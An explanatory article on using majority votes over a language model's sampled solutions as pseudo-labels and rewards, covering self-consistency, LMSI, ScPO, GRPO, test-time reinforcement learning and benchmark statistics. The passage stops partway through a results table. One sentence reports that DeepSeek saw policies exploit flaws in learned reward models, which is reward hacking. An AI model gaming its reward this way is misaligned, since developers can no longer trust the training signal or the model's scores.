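# Majority votes as training labels and rewards for language models

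## How language models sample, vote and learn from rewards

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. To improve a model at mathematics or science, developers usually train it on questions with known answers and reward the solutions that reach them. Majority-vote training doesn't need known answers. The model produces many solutions to the same question, a script counts the final answers, and training treats the most common one as correct. Since 2022, researchers have used these majority answers to select text for a model to imitate. Since 2025, they have also used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes training the model on the same questions they then test it on. The method is attractive because answer keys cost money and some questions have none. It is less obvious why it should work, because no information about the right answers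 comes from outside the model.

### Sampling a solution and reading off its answer

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words). It then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The same prompt can therefore give a different response each time.

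A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software draws each token with the probability the model computed. At another temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a choice between two tokens at 80% and 20% becomes roughly 94% and 6% at T = 0.5. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, so eight runs give the same solution and a vote can't change the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed the majority vote over sampled reasoning in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and drew their samples at 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.

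For questions that need several steps, the response should contain the working before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of their test problems when it wrote out the steps first, but only 5.2% when it was trained to output final answers directly.

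A short parser then extracts the final answer. Wang and colleagues gave the model worked examples that all ended in the phrase "The answer is", and took the first number after that phrase as the model's answer. The parser ignores the reasoning, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts the same as a sound one. It also has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, or it will split their votes. The method suits competition mathematics partly because a script can match equivalent answers. The problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), for example, have unique answers once a script has normalised the notation. Essays on the causes of a war have no majority answer because they can't be matched this way.

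### One question, eight solutions

One of the sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print concerns a Mrs. Lim, who milks her cows twice a day. She got 68 gallons yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and this morning 18 fewer than yesterday morning. She sold some in the afternoon, has 24 gallons left, and charges $3.50 a gallon. The revenue is $616: 200 gallons in all, 176 of them sold. Suppose a model samples eight solutions, invented here for illustration, with these results:

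| Final answer | Solutions | How the solution gets there |
|---|---|---|
| $616 | 3 | Correct working |
| $700 | 2 | Forgets the 24 gallons left over |
| $441 | 1 | Leaves out this morning's milk |
| $665 | 1 | Subtracts the 18 gallons from the evening figure |
| $742 | 1 | Adds the 18 gallons instead of subtracting |

The majority vote is $616, the most frequent answer, with three of the eight votes. Strictly, this is a plurality, but researchers call it a majority. If training treats $616 as the correct answer, it is a pseudo-label. The gold label is the answer in the key, which here is also $616.

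The score on this question depends on the metric. Three of the eight solutions are correct, so pass@1, the average share of single samples that are correct, is 37.5%. Some papers call this average avg@8 when it is taken over eight samples. The majority answer is correct, so the question scores a full point on maj@8, the share of questions whose majority answer over eight samples is correct. Pass@8 gives credit if at least one of the eight solutions is correct, even if there is no way to tell which one.

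Now suppose one of the three correct solutions also omits the leftover milk. Three solutions then give $700 and two give $616, so the pseudo-label is wrong. Pass@1 falls only to 25%, but the question's maj@8 score drops from one to zero. Two measures track how far such errors spread in training. Label accuracy is the share of questions whose pseudo-label equals the gold label. It is calculated in the same way as maj@n, using the votes from training. Reward accuracy is the share of solutions that would receive the same reward under the gold label as under the pseudo-label. In the altered example it is three in eight, because the solutions ending in $441, $665 and $742 get no reward under either label and the other five get the wrong reward.

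### Imitation and reinforcement

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a chosen set of texts. It adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of those texts becomes more probable. The texts can come from people, or from the model itself after a filter has removed the bad ones.

In reinforcement learning the model generates fresh responses during training, a reward function gives each of them a number, and the update makes some responses more probable and others less. Each complete response is a rollout. The model in this role is the policy, which simply means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Whether an update reinforces or suppresses a rollout depends on its advantage, its reward relative to the other rollouts for the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the version now in wide use, Group Relative Policy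 Optimization or GRPO. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the first milk example, let a rollout earn 1 for $616 and 0 for anything else. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each of the three correct rollouts gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the other five about −0.77. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so training suppresses the good early steps of a failed solution together with the bad one. GRPO also limits how much any one update can change the policy, and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

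With rewards of 0 and 1 the formula simplifies. If a share p of the group earns the reward, those rollouts get an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and the rest get −√(p/(1−p)). A lone success among eight therefore receives about +2.65, twice the push of a success that two others share. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this side effect: dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update, apart from the drift penalty. (The formula would divide zero by zero there, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator. Papers also differ in how they compute the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, which shifts the numbers slightly.)

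GRPO differs from imitation mainly in how it weights texts. Fine-tuning gives every chosen text a weight of 1 and ignores the rejected ones, whereas GRPO also lowers the probability of rollouts that scored below their group's average. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and found that GRPO worked better than fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. Fine-tuning worked better with solutions sampled from the model as it changed than with a fixed batch from the starting model. These comparisons used answer keys to judge correctness, so they do not establish what happens when the labels come from a vote.

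A reward is verifiable when a fixed rule can compute it from the response, such as by comparing the final answer with a stored one or running a program against tests. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with verifiable rewards, plus a small rule about formatting, sampling 16 rollouts per question at temperature 1. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit their flaws, which is called reward hacking. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting over the trained model's answers brought accuracy to 86.7%. Using agreement with the majority as the reward keeps the exact comparison but replaces the stored answer with a pseudo-label, which may be wrong.

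### The benchmarks

Five sets of questions account for most of the results in this field.

- GSM8K, by Cobbe and colleagues, consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing.
- MATH-500 is a random selection of 500 problems from the test part of the MATH dataset, which, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) describes it, holds 12,500 competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing.
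- AMC stands for the American Mathematics Competitions, and its size varies: *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses 40 problems from the 2023 contests, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) a set of 83.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder and supplies 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, according to *When2Think* (2026).
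- GPQA has 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level; most papers use the Diamond subset of 198, on which, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes, random guessing scores 25%.

Scores on the small test sets are noisy. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on AIME and AMC. Averaging over several samples per question reduces this noise considerably. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, AIME scores averaged over eight rollouts had a standard deviation of 2 points. Gains of two or three points on AIME are still hard to interpret, and averaging more rollouts does not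 make the 30 questions representative of mathematics.

### Which questions the model trains on

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, distinguish two sources of unlabeled questions. One is an outside pool, which can be of any size. After training the model on it, the researchers test the model on separate questions to measure whether the improvement carries over to new problems.

The other source is the test itself. The model trains on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers, and the researchers then score it on the same questions. This is called test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL. For AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues ran 80 training episodes on the same 30 problems. The score therefore measures performance after practice on those particular problems, and isn't directly comparable with the score of a model that hasn't had that practice. This training may suit a user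 who wants to solve a given batch of hard questions and cares less about general skill. Learning aimed at a given set of unlabeled cases has an older name, transductive learning, which Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) survey in *Self-Training* as a relative of self-training.

Both settings are meant to avoid the need for an answer key. A verifiable reward is computed automatically, but someone has to supply an answer or a test for every new question, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe that this becomes expensive in expert fields. Open research questions have no answer key at all. Paid labels can also be wrong. In another sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues, six guests drink 36 sodas down by 9, 8 and 5; the written solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and gets 11 left over, when the answer is 14. Cobbe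 and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors. Errors are more common in harder material. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong annotations at about 20% in PRM800K, a dataset that trained annotators had labeled carefully. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that experts who hold or are pursuing doctorates in the relevant field answer 65% of GPQA questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards.

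Training a model on its own guesses predates language models of this kind. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained image classifiers on unlabeled pictures by treating the class with the highest predicted probability as the true one. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that a model trained with the naive form of this method overfits to its own incorrect labels, a problem called confirmation bias.

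## When the most common answer is the correct one

Confirmation bias starts from wrong labels, so it depends heavily on how often the majority answer is wrong before training begins. For each question, the majority vote estimates the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong.

### What more votes converge to

At a fixed temperature, a model's probability of giving a particular final answer to a question is the combined probability of all the solutions that end in that answer. The most probable answer is the mode. Solutions are sampled independently, so as the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability. Unless two answers tie for the highest probability, the vote eventually settles on the mode, whether or not the mode matches the gold label.

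Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that drawing more samples moves the vote's accuracy on a question towards 100% if the model's most common answer is correct, and towards zero if it is wrong. Over a whole benchmark, maj@n therefore levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct.

In one example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, generated 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. About 27% of single solutions were correct. The accuracy of the majority answer levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 256. So for 43% of the problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once, but it was not the most common answer.

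### Why the threshold is not one half

The classical result on voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. If independent jurors face a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability p above one half, the majority verdict is more likely to be right as the jury grows, whereas if p is below one half, it is more likely to be wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a lower bound of 1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²) on the probability that the majority of n jurors is right when p is above one half.

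The threshold is one half with two answers because any probability the correct answer lacks goes to the single wrong one. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so a correct answer with a probability of 0.30 wins the vote in the long run if no wrong answer reaches 0.30, even though the model is wrong 70% of the time. The correct answer only has to be the most probable answer, or mode. How reliably a vote returns the mode depends on the margin γ, the gap between the mode's probability and the runner-up's. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K votes over A possible answers return the mode with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)exp(−Kγ²/2). The proof bounds the chance of losing to each other answer separately and adds up the A − 1 bounds.

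This makes a large difference on real questions. In the MATH-500 data, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved only 20% of the problems more than half the time. The other 25 points of the 45% ceiling came from problems where the correct answer got less than half the votes but still led, because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

The jury theorem also assumes that jurors vote independently, which human jurors often don't. Repeated samples from one model come very close to independence. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions and found a correlation of only 0.0007 between attempts at the same problem, after adjusting for its difficulty. But all the samples come from the same distribution, so if the model misunderstands a concept, each new sample has the same chance of making the same mistake. Adding samples reduces random error but doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

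### Two questions, 16 and 64 votes

Take two invented questions. On question A the correct answer has probability 0.40 and four wrong answers have 0.15 each. On question B the correct answer has 0.35, one wrong rival has 0.45, and the remaining 0.20 scatters so thinly that none of those answers can win. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) writes the chance that a vote picks a given answer as a sum over all possible vote counts. With a random choice between tied leaders, that method gives roughly these figures:

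| Votes | A: right label | B: right label | B: the rival's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| 16 | 79% | 33% | 67% |
| 64 | 99% | 18% | 82% |

The model answers question A incorrectly more often than correctly, but 64 votes still produce the correct label almost every time. This is because the correct answer gets, on average, 16 more votes than each wrong answer, with a standard deviation of about 5.6.

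On question B, the rival answer leads the correct one by an average of only 1.6 after 16 votes, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so the correct answer often wins by chance. After 64 votes, the average lead is 6.4 and the standard deviation is 7.1, so the correct answer wins less often. After 256 votes, the majority label would be correct only about 4% of the time. The correct answer can win here only through sampling noise, and adding votes makes that noise smaller relative to the rival's lead.

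The general bounds are much weaker than these figures. For question A with 64 votes, the formula with the margin guarantees only a 46% chance of the right label, while the actual chance is 99%. The formula needs about 190 votes to guarantee 99%. The bounds describe the direction and rate of convergence, but they are of little use for choosing how many samples to draw.

### The original self-consistency results

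Wang and colleagues called their 2022 method self-consistency and used it only to answer questions, not to train a model. They hypothesized that correct solutions, even when they use different reasoning, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. They sampled 40 solutions per question, repeated the experiment ten times, and compared the most common answer with the answer from a single solution generated at temperature 0.

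Majority voting raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weaker models gained less. LaMDA-137B went from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. That fits the convergence argument, since if a model seldom reaches the right answer, that answer will seldom be its most common one. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored zero with and without the vote.

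They also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model assigned to the whole solution. On GSM8K, this gave PaLM-540B 74.1% accuracy, practically the same as an unweighted vote. The model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions to the same question, so a solution's probability was little help in judging whether it was right. The number of different solutions that reached the same answer was more useful.

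### How often the majority is wrong

The most common answer is still wrong on some GSM8K problems, even though the benchmark is easy for later models. Bay and Yearick analysed logs with 10,000 samples per problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a correct answer at least once for nearly every problem, but its majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 87%. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97%.

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of questions with a false majority across benchmarks and found that it rises sharply with difficulty. Their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, show how steep the rise is. The last column is 100% minus the column before it:

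| Benchmark | Single solution correct | Majority of 16 correct | Majority of 16 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 80.8% |

A model that starts training on AIME 2024 from this position gets the wrong pseudo-label on about four in five questions. But the share depends on the model as much as on the questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after training with answer keys, gave a wrong most common answer on only about 13% of the same questions.

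A wrong majority can also be weak. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the vote rarely produces a false consensus when questions are far beyond a model, as those in AIME 2025 are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The most common answer is still wrong, but few solutions share it. The same model suffered its worst losses on MATH-500, where it was good enough to produce plausible wrong answers that received many votes, and training then reinforced them. So the share of wrong labels rises with difficulty, but the damage per wrong label may be greatest at moderate difficulty.

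### Why a stable vote can still be wrong

A trainer without an answer key sees only the votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, work out how reliable a majority vote is when the number of rollouts is finite. They assume that each question has two possible answers and that the majority is taken over an odd number m of independent rollouts from a fixed policy. Let ρ be the probability that one rollout is correct.

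They then separate two sources of error. The first, population-majority bias, occurs when ρ is below one half, which makes the model's more probable answer wrong. The second, finite-rollout variation, is the chance that the sampled majority differs from the more probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Only the second depends on m, and it is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). For ρ = 0.7, the bound is 7.7% with 32 rollouts and 0.6% with 64.

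The bound is the same for ρ = 0.3, where it limits the chance that the vote avoids the wrong label. A small value means that another batch of rollouts would very probably give the same pseudo-label, whether or not that label is correct. If every question's ρ is at least γ away from one half, the average rate of wrong labels stays within exp(−2mγ²) of the share of questions with a wrong mode. Adding rollouts or training questions doesn't remove that share from their bound on the trained model's error. They conclude that a trainer generally can't detect it without outside supervision.

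Their experiments fit this analysis. Increasing the number of rollouts from 16 to 32 to 64 made the pseudo-labels of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct steadier on AMC. But when they trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, agreement rose towards 100% while label accuracy stayed near zero. The main weakness of the analysis is that it assumes only two possible answers. Taken literally, it would predict that voting fails on question A above, where the correct answer wins with less than half the probability.

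On GSM8K, answers with more agreement are right more often, so a large vote share is some evidence of correctness. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) derive when it guarantees correctness. Suppose no single wrong answer ever takes more than half of the model's total probability of error. Then no wrong answer can have a probability above one half, so any answer above one half must be correct. The threshold is lower if errors are spread more evenly, but if they all fall on one wrong answer, no level of agreement short of certainty is enough.

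One study tested whether agreement can certify an answer as correct, using models that read charts. It redrew the same data in eight styles, so the correct answer stayed fixed. On a typical question where the most common answer was wrong, a single wrong answer accounted for two thirds to three quarters of the total probability of error, so agreement would have to exceed that level to certify an answer. Estimating the threshold also requires questions with known answers, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

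In a small vote, the winner's share overstates, on average, the model's probability of giving that answer, because the winner is chosen partly by chance. If two answers each have probability 0.5, the winner of a 16-sample vote averages about 60% of the votes.

### Which questions suit a vote

Majority voting requires a question with only one correct answer, and that answer must be short and extractable by a script. If a question asks for any number with a certain property, correct solutions may each give a different number, and a common wrong answer may get more votes than any of them. Extraction can also fail. Bay and Yearick reported no voting results for the MATH problems in the 10,000-sample logs because their script for reading numbers couldn't parse answers written as expressions.

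Someone also has to decide which answers count as equal and what happens in a tie. *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (2026) groups AIME answers that differ by less than 0.5 and picks at random between tied groups. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, group mathematically equivalent answers and do not accept a leader that is tied. The tie rule may look like a detail, but on question B about one ballot in ten with 16 votes ends level between the correct answer and its rival. (Other voting rules give some solutions more weight than others, which changes what the vote converges to.)

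The hardest condition to check is that errors lead to different wrong answers. An AIME question has a thousand possible answers, so unrelated errors can easily lead to different ones, but related errors tend to lead to the same one. On 94% of the problems in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairs of solutions with the same wrong answer were more likely to share a basic logical error than pairs with different wrong answers. The two solutions that omitted Mrs. Lim's leftover milk both arrived at $700 for this reason. Misleading wording in a question is therefore more likely to make the majority wrong than a long calculation with many chances for error.

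Multiple-choice questions concentrate errors on a few wrong options. With four options, a model that picks the right one 30% of the time must pick one of the others at least 23% of the time, and a tempting wrong option can easily pass 30%. Random guesses are also right a quarter of the time, so even when the majority answer is correct, training can reinforce solutions with worthless reasoning. Voting can still help. Wang and colleagues used it to raise PaLM-540B's accuracy on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra questions, from 35.8% to 48.3%.

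Majority votes have a more mixed record as a source of training rewards. Wang, Wang and colleagues applied TTRL to five small models, whose scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points on the four-option GPQA questions but rose by 4.7 to 17.1 points on MATH-500. The four-option format may explain the difference, but so may the models' initial GPQA scores, which were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Liao and colleagues used TTRL on logic puzzles in which each of two speakers either always lies or always tells the truth, so only four combinations are possible, and accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%.

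Majority voting does not work for proofs. Every attempted proof ends in the statement to be proved, so a vote on the conclusion would be unanimous and would not separate valid proofs from invalid ones. A vote on the arguments also fails, because two valid proofs may have hardly a line in common. Wang and colleagues suggested that voting could extend to free text if there were a good measure of whether two responses agree, but for proofs that measure would have to detect when two different arguments are both sound. If a proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker can verify it directly, so no vote is needed.

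## Fine-tuning on solutions that reach the majority answer

The simplest way to train on a vote is to have the model imitate the solutions that reached the winning answer. Huang, Gu and colleagues did this with PaLM-540B in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (October 2022). They called the trained model Language Model Self-Improved (LMSI), and later papers use that name for the method. The method works in rounds of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. Majority-vote training mostly took this form until 2024. From 2025, the main form was online reinforcement learning, which recomputes the labels as the model changes, so the results in this section are mainly of historical interest.

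### The same loop with an answer key

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had published a similar loop, *STaR*, in March 2022, but they filtered solutions with gold labels. They gave GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it attempt every training question. They kept the solutions that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and used the resulting model for the next round of attempts.

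A question the model gets wrong adds nothing to the training data, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a step they called rationalization: they showed the model the correct answer, asked it for reasoning that led to that answer, and deleted the hint from the prompt before training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, prompting alone gave 36.6% accuracy, the basic loop 68.8%, and the loop with rationalization 72.5%. On GSM8K the three figures were 3.1%, 10.1% and 10.7%.

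Rationalization is hard to carry over to unlabeled questions. The only hint would be the pseudo-label, and if that were wrong, the model would practise justifying a wrong answer. The filter carries over easily, and Zelikman and colleagues suggested near the end of their paper that a majority answer could replace the known one. They also found that when they sampled more solutions at higher temperatures, more solutions reached the correct answer through bad reasoning, and the trained models got worse. This warning applies to LMSI as well.

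### LMSI step by step

For each training question, Huang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions from PaLM-540B at temperature 0.7. They kept every solution that ended in the most common answer and discarded the rest.

In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, then tips 20% of the total. Two of the three printed solutions add up the food to get $90, add an $18 tip and reach $108. The third calculates the tip on the entrees alone, which gives $16, and leaves the appetizer out of the total, so it reaches $96. The majority answer is $108, so the $96 solution does not enter the training data.

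The filter checks only the final answer. One of the worked examples that Huang and colleagues list for their GSM8K prompts contains the line "35 - 2 = 35" and then gives the correct answer, 33. If the model had written that solution itself, the filter would have kept it.

Each selected solution became four training examples. Two required the model to reproduce the whole solution, and two required only the final answer. Within each pair, one prompt began with worked examples and the other did not. This mix of formats was meant to keep the model from overfitting to one style of prompt. With up to 32 solutions per question, each in four formats, the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K could supply almost 960,000 examples. Fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 320,000 in all. The main experiments used a single round, in which the model before fine-tuning produced all the solutions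 and labels.

### Wrong majorities add fewer examples

Huang and colleagues had no way to remove questions with a wrong majority answer, and they set no minimum vote share for the training-set questions. They relied instead on wrong majority answers tending to get fewer votes. To check this, they calculated the share of the 32 solutions to each GSM8K training question that reached the majority answer, which they called its confidence. They then used the answer key to measure how often the majority was correct at each confidence level, and found that accuracy rose with confidence.

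This matters because each question contributes one set of examples for every solution that reaches the majority answer. Suppose the majority is correct on 80 of 100 questions, with an average of 24 such solutions per question, and wrong on the other 20, with an average of 10. The filter keeps 1,920 solutions with correct answers and 200 with wrong ones. A fifth of the labels are wrong, but only about 9% of the solutions used for training end in a wrong answer.

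The protection is weaker when many solutions make the same error. If a misleading phrase leads 28 of 32 solutions to the same wrong answer, that question adds 112 examples of the mistake. The protection may also be weaker for small models. In the conference version of the paper, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that a model's confidence becomes a better guide to its accuracy as the model grows, and that it is reasonably reliable on some tasks for models above 10 billion parameters.

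### Results on PaLM-540B

Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of six datasets and tested it on questions outside the training data. DROP tests numerical reasoning about a passage, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice science and commonsense tests, and the two ANLI sets require judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Benchmark | Single solution, before | Single solution, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
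|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

The paper's headline gains, such as 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, compare majority-vote accuracy before and after training. The gains in single-solution accuracy are larger on every benchmark. On GSM8K, one solution from the trained model was almost as accurate as a vote by the original model, and on the last three benchmarks it was more accurate. A vote over five solutions from the trained model also beat a vote over 32 from the original on GSM8K, so the trained model needs much less compute to reach the same accuracy.

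The filter explains most of this. For each question, it keeps only the model's own samples that end in the majority answer. A model that imitated them perfectly would give that answer every time, so its pass@1 on the training questions would equal the label accuracy. Researchers call this sharpening, because it moves probability towards answers the model already favours. Voting then adds less after training. On GSM8K, its gain fell from 17.9 points to 8.6.

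Sharpening each question separately would leave its most common answer unchanged, so it could improve the vote only where the top answers were almost equally common. The 7.7-point gain on GSM8K suggests that something also transferred between questions, making the correct answer the most common one on some test questions where it had not been before. However, the comparison slightly favours the trained model. Huang and colleagues sampled solutions for the vote at temperature 0.7 before training and 1.2 after it, and they chose 1.2 because it gave the best results on GSM8K and DROP themselves. The single-solution figures don't have this problem.

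In 2022, a GSM8K score of 82.1% was close to the record of 82.3%, held by a system that combined 100 solutions with a trained verifier. Later models score far higher. The main gap in the LMSI experiments is the lack of a run that trained PaLM-540B on solutions filtered by gold labels. The experiments therefore show that the pseudo-labels helped, but not how much the wrong ones reduced accuracy.

### Which parts of the method mattered

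To test whether the reasoning was necessary, Huang and colleagues trained PaLM-540B on the final answers alone. Single-solution accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, compared with 73.5% for the full method, so the answers account for about 5 points of the full method's 17-point gain. The 2023 version adds a run that kept the reasoning but used only one prompt format, the one with worked examples. Accuracy in that run was 69.4%, so mixing formats added about 4 points.

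They also trained one model on questions from all six datasets and tested it on tasks it had not trained on. The largest gains came on ANLI-A1, which rose from 68.8% to 79.2%, and on the two parts of MNLI, which rose by 8 to 10 points. Both are inference tasks of the same kind as two of the training sets. On the three tasks that Huang and colleagues themselves describe as significantly different from the training data, the gains were much smaller:

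- AQuA, the five-option algebra questions, rose from 35.8% to 39.0%.
- StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, rose from 75.3% to 77.8%.
- RTE, another inference task with its own prompts, rose from 79.1% to 80.1%.

The model can also generate its own training questions. Huang and colleagues put several of ten real GSM8K questions in random order in a prompt and had PaLM-540B continue with new ones. They kept the questions on which the model's answers agreed strongly. Training on these raised single-solution accuracy to 66.2% and majority-vote accuracy to 78.1%. Training on real questions raised them to 73.5% and 82.1%, so the generated questions produced more than half of the single-solution gain achieved with real ones.

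Fine-tuning smaller models on the large model's solutions raised GSM8K accuracy from 5.0% to 33.4% for PaLM-8B and from 29.7% to 57.4% for PaLM-62B. This is distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one, so it is not evidence that small models can teach themselves. When UL2-20B trained on its own majority answers, its GSM8K accuracy rose only from 5.4% to 6.1%, and its single-solution accuracy on ANLI-A2 fell slightly. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that LMSI suits large models. Later results suggest that starting accuracy matters more than size, since an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 that began at 41% on GSM8K gained more than 12 points from one round of LMSI.

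### Turning votes into preferred and rejected solutions

That later result comes from *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which used LMSI as a baseline for its own method, ScPO. LMSI discards the solutions that lose the vote, but ScPO uses some of them as examples of what to avoid.

Prasad and colleagues built on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each question, they sampled eight solutions and counted the votes for each answer. They picked the preferred solution at random from those that reached the most common answer, and the rejected one from those that reached the least common answer. They dropped questions where the most common answer had less than half the votes.

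Suppose five of eight solutions to the Mrs. Lim problem give $616, two give $700 and one gives $441. ScPO uses one of the five as the preferred solution and the $441 solution as the rejected one. It doesn't use the two $700 solutions, although $700 is the more common wrong answer. If only three solutions had given $616, as in the original example, ScPO would have skipped the question.

Each pair gets a weight w = (V⁺ − V⁻)/k, where V⁺ and V⁻ are the votes for the two answers and k is the number of solutions. Here w = (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. Training then minimises

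−w log σ(β log[P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)] − β log[P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)]) − (αw/|y⁺|) log P(y⁺)

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected solutions, P is their probability under the model in training, P₀ is their probability under the model that began the round, |y⁺| is the length of the preferred solution, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constants β and α were 0.5 and 1. The first term rewards the model for raising the preferred solution relative to the rejected one. The model could satisfy it by making both less probable, as long as the rejected one fell further. The second term is ordinary imitation of the preferred solution and works against that.

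The weights helped single-solution accuracy. In the first round, they raised it from 58.5% to 61.0% on GSM8K and from 15.9% to 17.4% on MATH. In the second round, however, majority-vote accuracy on MATH was a point higher without them.

Prasad and colleagues used the MATH answer key to measure the trade-off in setting a minimum vote share. The quality column shows the accuracy of the preferred solutions minus that of the rejected ones. The untrained model scored 14.5%.

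| Minimum vote share | Pairs | Quality of pairs | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

Fine-tuning on cleaner pairs helped until too few were left. With a minimum of 70%, the pairs were the cleanest, but the model gained almost nothing.

### How close the votes came to gold labels

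Prasad and colleagues also compared training on pairs from the vote with training on pairs from the answer key, which the LMSI paper did not do. They trained Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, separately on each kind of pair for two rounds. The single solutions come from decoding at temperature 0.

| Training | GSM8K, single | GSM8K, vote of 8 | MATH, single | MATH, vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
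| None | 41.2% | 51.8% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| LMSI, round 1 | 53.5% | 63.9% | 16.8% | 22.9% |
| LMSI, round 2 | 56.7% | 62.6% | 17.0% | 20.2% |
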